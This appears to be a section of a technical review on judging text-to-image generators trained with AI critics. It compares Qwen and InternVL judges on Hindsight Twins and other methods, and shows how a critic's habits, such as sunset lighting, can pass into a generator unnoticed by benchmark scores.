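*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compared the same Flow-GRPO generator with its untrained version on 398 prompts. The trained generator made one picture for each prompt. The untrained one made 16 for each, and InternVL3.5-8B, a multimodal model, picked the best. Based on human labels, the trained generator was ahead by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another.

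In the first check, a detector-based judge measured a lead almost twice as large as the one humans found, while a Qwen judge found no lead at all. The detector was a different model from the one used in training, but it applied the same GenEval rules and wrongly rejected more correct pictures from the untrained generator than from the trained one. The Qwen judge made the opposite mistake and accepted too many of the wrong pictures that InternVL had picked. A developer could therefore have reported a large gain or none, depending on which judge they chose.

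For MJ-BENCH in 2024, Chen, Du and colleagues trained image generators on feedback from different judges and had people assess the results. The human assessments led to conclusions similar to those from the benchmark's labelled pairs, so a judge's accuracy on those pairs was a reasonable guide to how well it could train a generator. But ranking judges as trainers doesn't show how much of the increase in any judge's scores reflects better images.

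### Hindsight Twins under two judges

A judge can also act as a critic, explaining what is wrong with a picture and rewriting the prompt. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce Hindsight Twins, a training method that uses such a critic. Their critic is Qwen3-VL-32B, and *GenEval 2*'s official judge is the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. To check for same-family bias, they also had InternVL3.5-38B answer the same questions about the pictures.

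The table shows the geometric Soft-TIFA scores before and after training. Each row uses a version of the trained generator that both judges scored. For the first three rows, the generator trained on half of the benchmark's 800 prompts and was tested on the other half. For the last row, it trained on 800 new prompts of the same kind.

| Generator | Official Qwen judge | Gain | InternVL judge | Gain |
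|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 10.8 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 11.1 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 1.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, new training prompts | 31.8 → 49.0 | 17.2 | 48.8 → 62.8 | 14.0 |

The three generators trained by a Qwen critic did not show consistently larger gains under the Qwen judge than under InternVL, as they should have if the Qwen judge favoured them. The gains were two to three points larger for Qwen-Image-2512 but smaller for the other two. All three generators also improved by 1.1 to 6.8 points when scored by GenEval's detector, which isn't a language model.

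With InternVL as the critic, Stable Diffusion's official score rose to only 25.4, about half the gain from the Qwen critic. InternVL was probably a weaker critic. The Qwen judge could instead prefer corrections from its own family, but InternVL's own scores also rose sharply after training with the Qwen critic.

### How a critic's habits pass into the generator

The critic's rewrites can affect more than the mistake they are meant to fix. If a picture for "four brown monkeys" shows only three, "four" is already in the prompt, so the critic writes a longer description, perhaps putting the four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. In Li and colleagues' tests, the critic typically expanded 10-word prompts to 22 to 25 words and added a background or lighting in 59% to 74% of the rewrites.

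The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call the positive self-teacher, trains the generator to respond to the short prompt as it would to the rewrite, so it learns the log and the sunset along with the number. Hindsight Twins fills the rewrite once with the correct phrase and once with the mistake, and trains on the difference:

target = v(user's prompt) + k × [v(rewrite with "four") − v(rewrite with "three")]

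Here v is the direction in which the generator would remove noise from an unfinished picture, given that text, and k sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both rewrites, so they largely cancel. Another method, the cross-author pair, subtracts the user's short prompt with "three" in it instead. That prompt doesn't mention the log or the sunset, so both remain in the target.

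To test whether habits pass into the generator, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene as lit by warm sunset light. On the same pictures, its pass-or-fail decisions matched those of the ordinary critic at least 98.9% of the time, so the instruction changed its style but hardly affected its diagnoses. InternVL then checked the test pictures for sunset light:

| Pictures with sunset light | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
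|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Positive self-teacher | 87.1% | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| Cross-author pair | 98.6% | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| Hindsight Twins | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Critics told to favour cold light or the look of vintage film had similar effects. A critic can also pass on a habit without being told to. With the ordinary critic, the positive self-teacher reduced the share of Stable Diffusion's pictures with plain backgrounds from 62.2% to 48.2%.

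In a further test, Li and colleagues put some of the unwanted scenery back into the Hindsight Twins target, at a quarter of the correction's strength. Stable Diffusion's official score still rose from 19.6 to 28.2, and its InternVL score from 35.4 to 46.4, but 95.4% of its pictures now had sunset light. Neither score reflected this change because none of the benchmark's questions covered lighting, although InternVL detected the sunsets when asked about them.

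Random mistakes by the critic did much less harm. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the critiques with ones written for other prompts, the official score after training fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, and sunset light stayed rare. Mistakes that vary from prompt to prompt partly cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates. So a judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor of whether it is safe to use for training. Li and colleagues used no human raters, so it's unknown how people would have rated the pictures overall.

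### Official evaluators in Rewriting Without a Rewriter

Abdulrahman and colleagues also trained on prompts rewritten by a Qwen model. Their main judge was another Qwen model, so a second opinion was important here too.

On GenEval, the gain was slightly larger under the official detector than under the Qwen judge, so a preference for Qwen's style can't explain it. Training on similar prompts may explain part of it, since 12,262 of the 65,612 training prompts were in GenEval's style. On DPG-Bench, which had no prompts in the training data, the gain of about one point under the official scorer was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.1 to 2.0).

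On WISE, the official scores rose much more:

| Generator | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 41.0 | 48.8 | 7.8 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 49.6 | 60.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 49.0 | 67.9 | 18.9 |

The official judge for this version of WISE is also a Qwen model, so these scores don't provide a check from outside the Qwen family. Following the benchmark's own rules does prevent the researchers from choosing a scoring method that suits them, but the GenEval result is better evidence that the improvement is real.

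### What a second judge catches

A second judge catches errors that are peculiar to the training judge. In the example with the dogs, suppose both judges are right about every picture except those with a half-hidden fourth dog:

| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Second judge that overlooks 80% of the same dogs | 68 | 95 | 27 |
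| Second judge that overlooks none of them | 60 | 75 | 15 |

The true gain is 15 points, but the second judge's figure of 27 seems to strongly confirm the training judge's 30. Developers could detect the problem by having people label a sample of pictures that the training judge passed, then checking how many of the wrong ones the second judge also passed.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* notes that InternVL3.5-8B uses a Qwen3 language model, so the larger InternVL model that checked Hindsight Twins may share some of Qwen's errors.

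Scoring several qualities separately makes a second judge more useful. *DiT-Reward* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash score pictures at 18 stages during training. The generator trained on the new reward scored higher every time for visual quality, realism and detail than one trained on the older HPSv3 reward. But it scored about 0.1 points lower on average, on a ten-point scale, for matching the prompt, a loss that a single overall score could have hidden.

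A judge also has to look for things the prompt didn't request. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 was asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and it added a person but still received a high score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds penalties for two known problems of this kind: unrequested garbled text and a drift towards photorealism even when the prompt requests a cartoon. It measures the drift by comparing each image with one the original generator made from the same prompt. But the model that checks for these problems also supplies the checklist rewards, so it may overlook the same faults in both roles.

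Benchmark developers could use the same kind of comparison without deciding in advance what to look for. They could show people 100 pairs of pictures, each with one from before training and one from after, and ask what had changed. People could notice that nearly all the new pictures were set at sunset without being asked about lighting.
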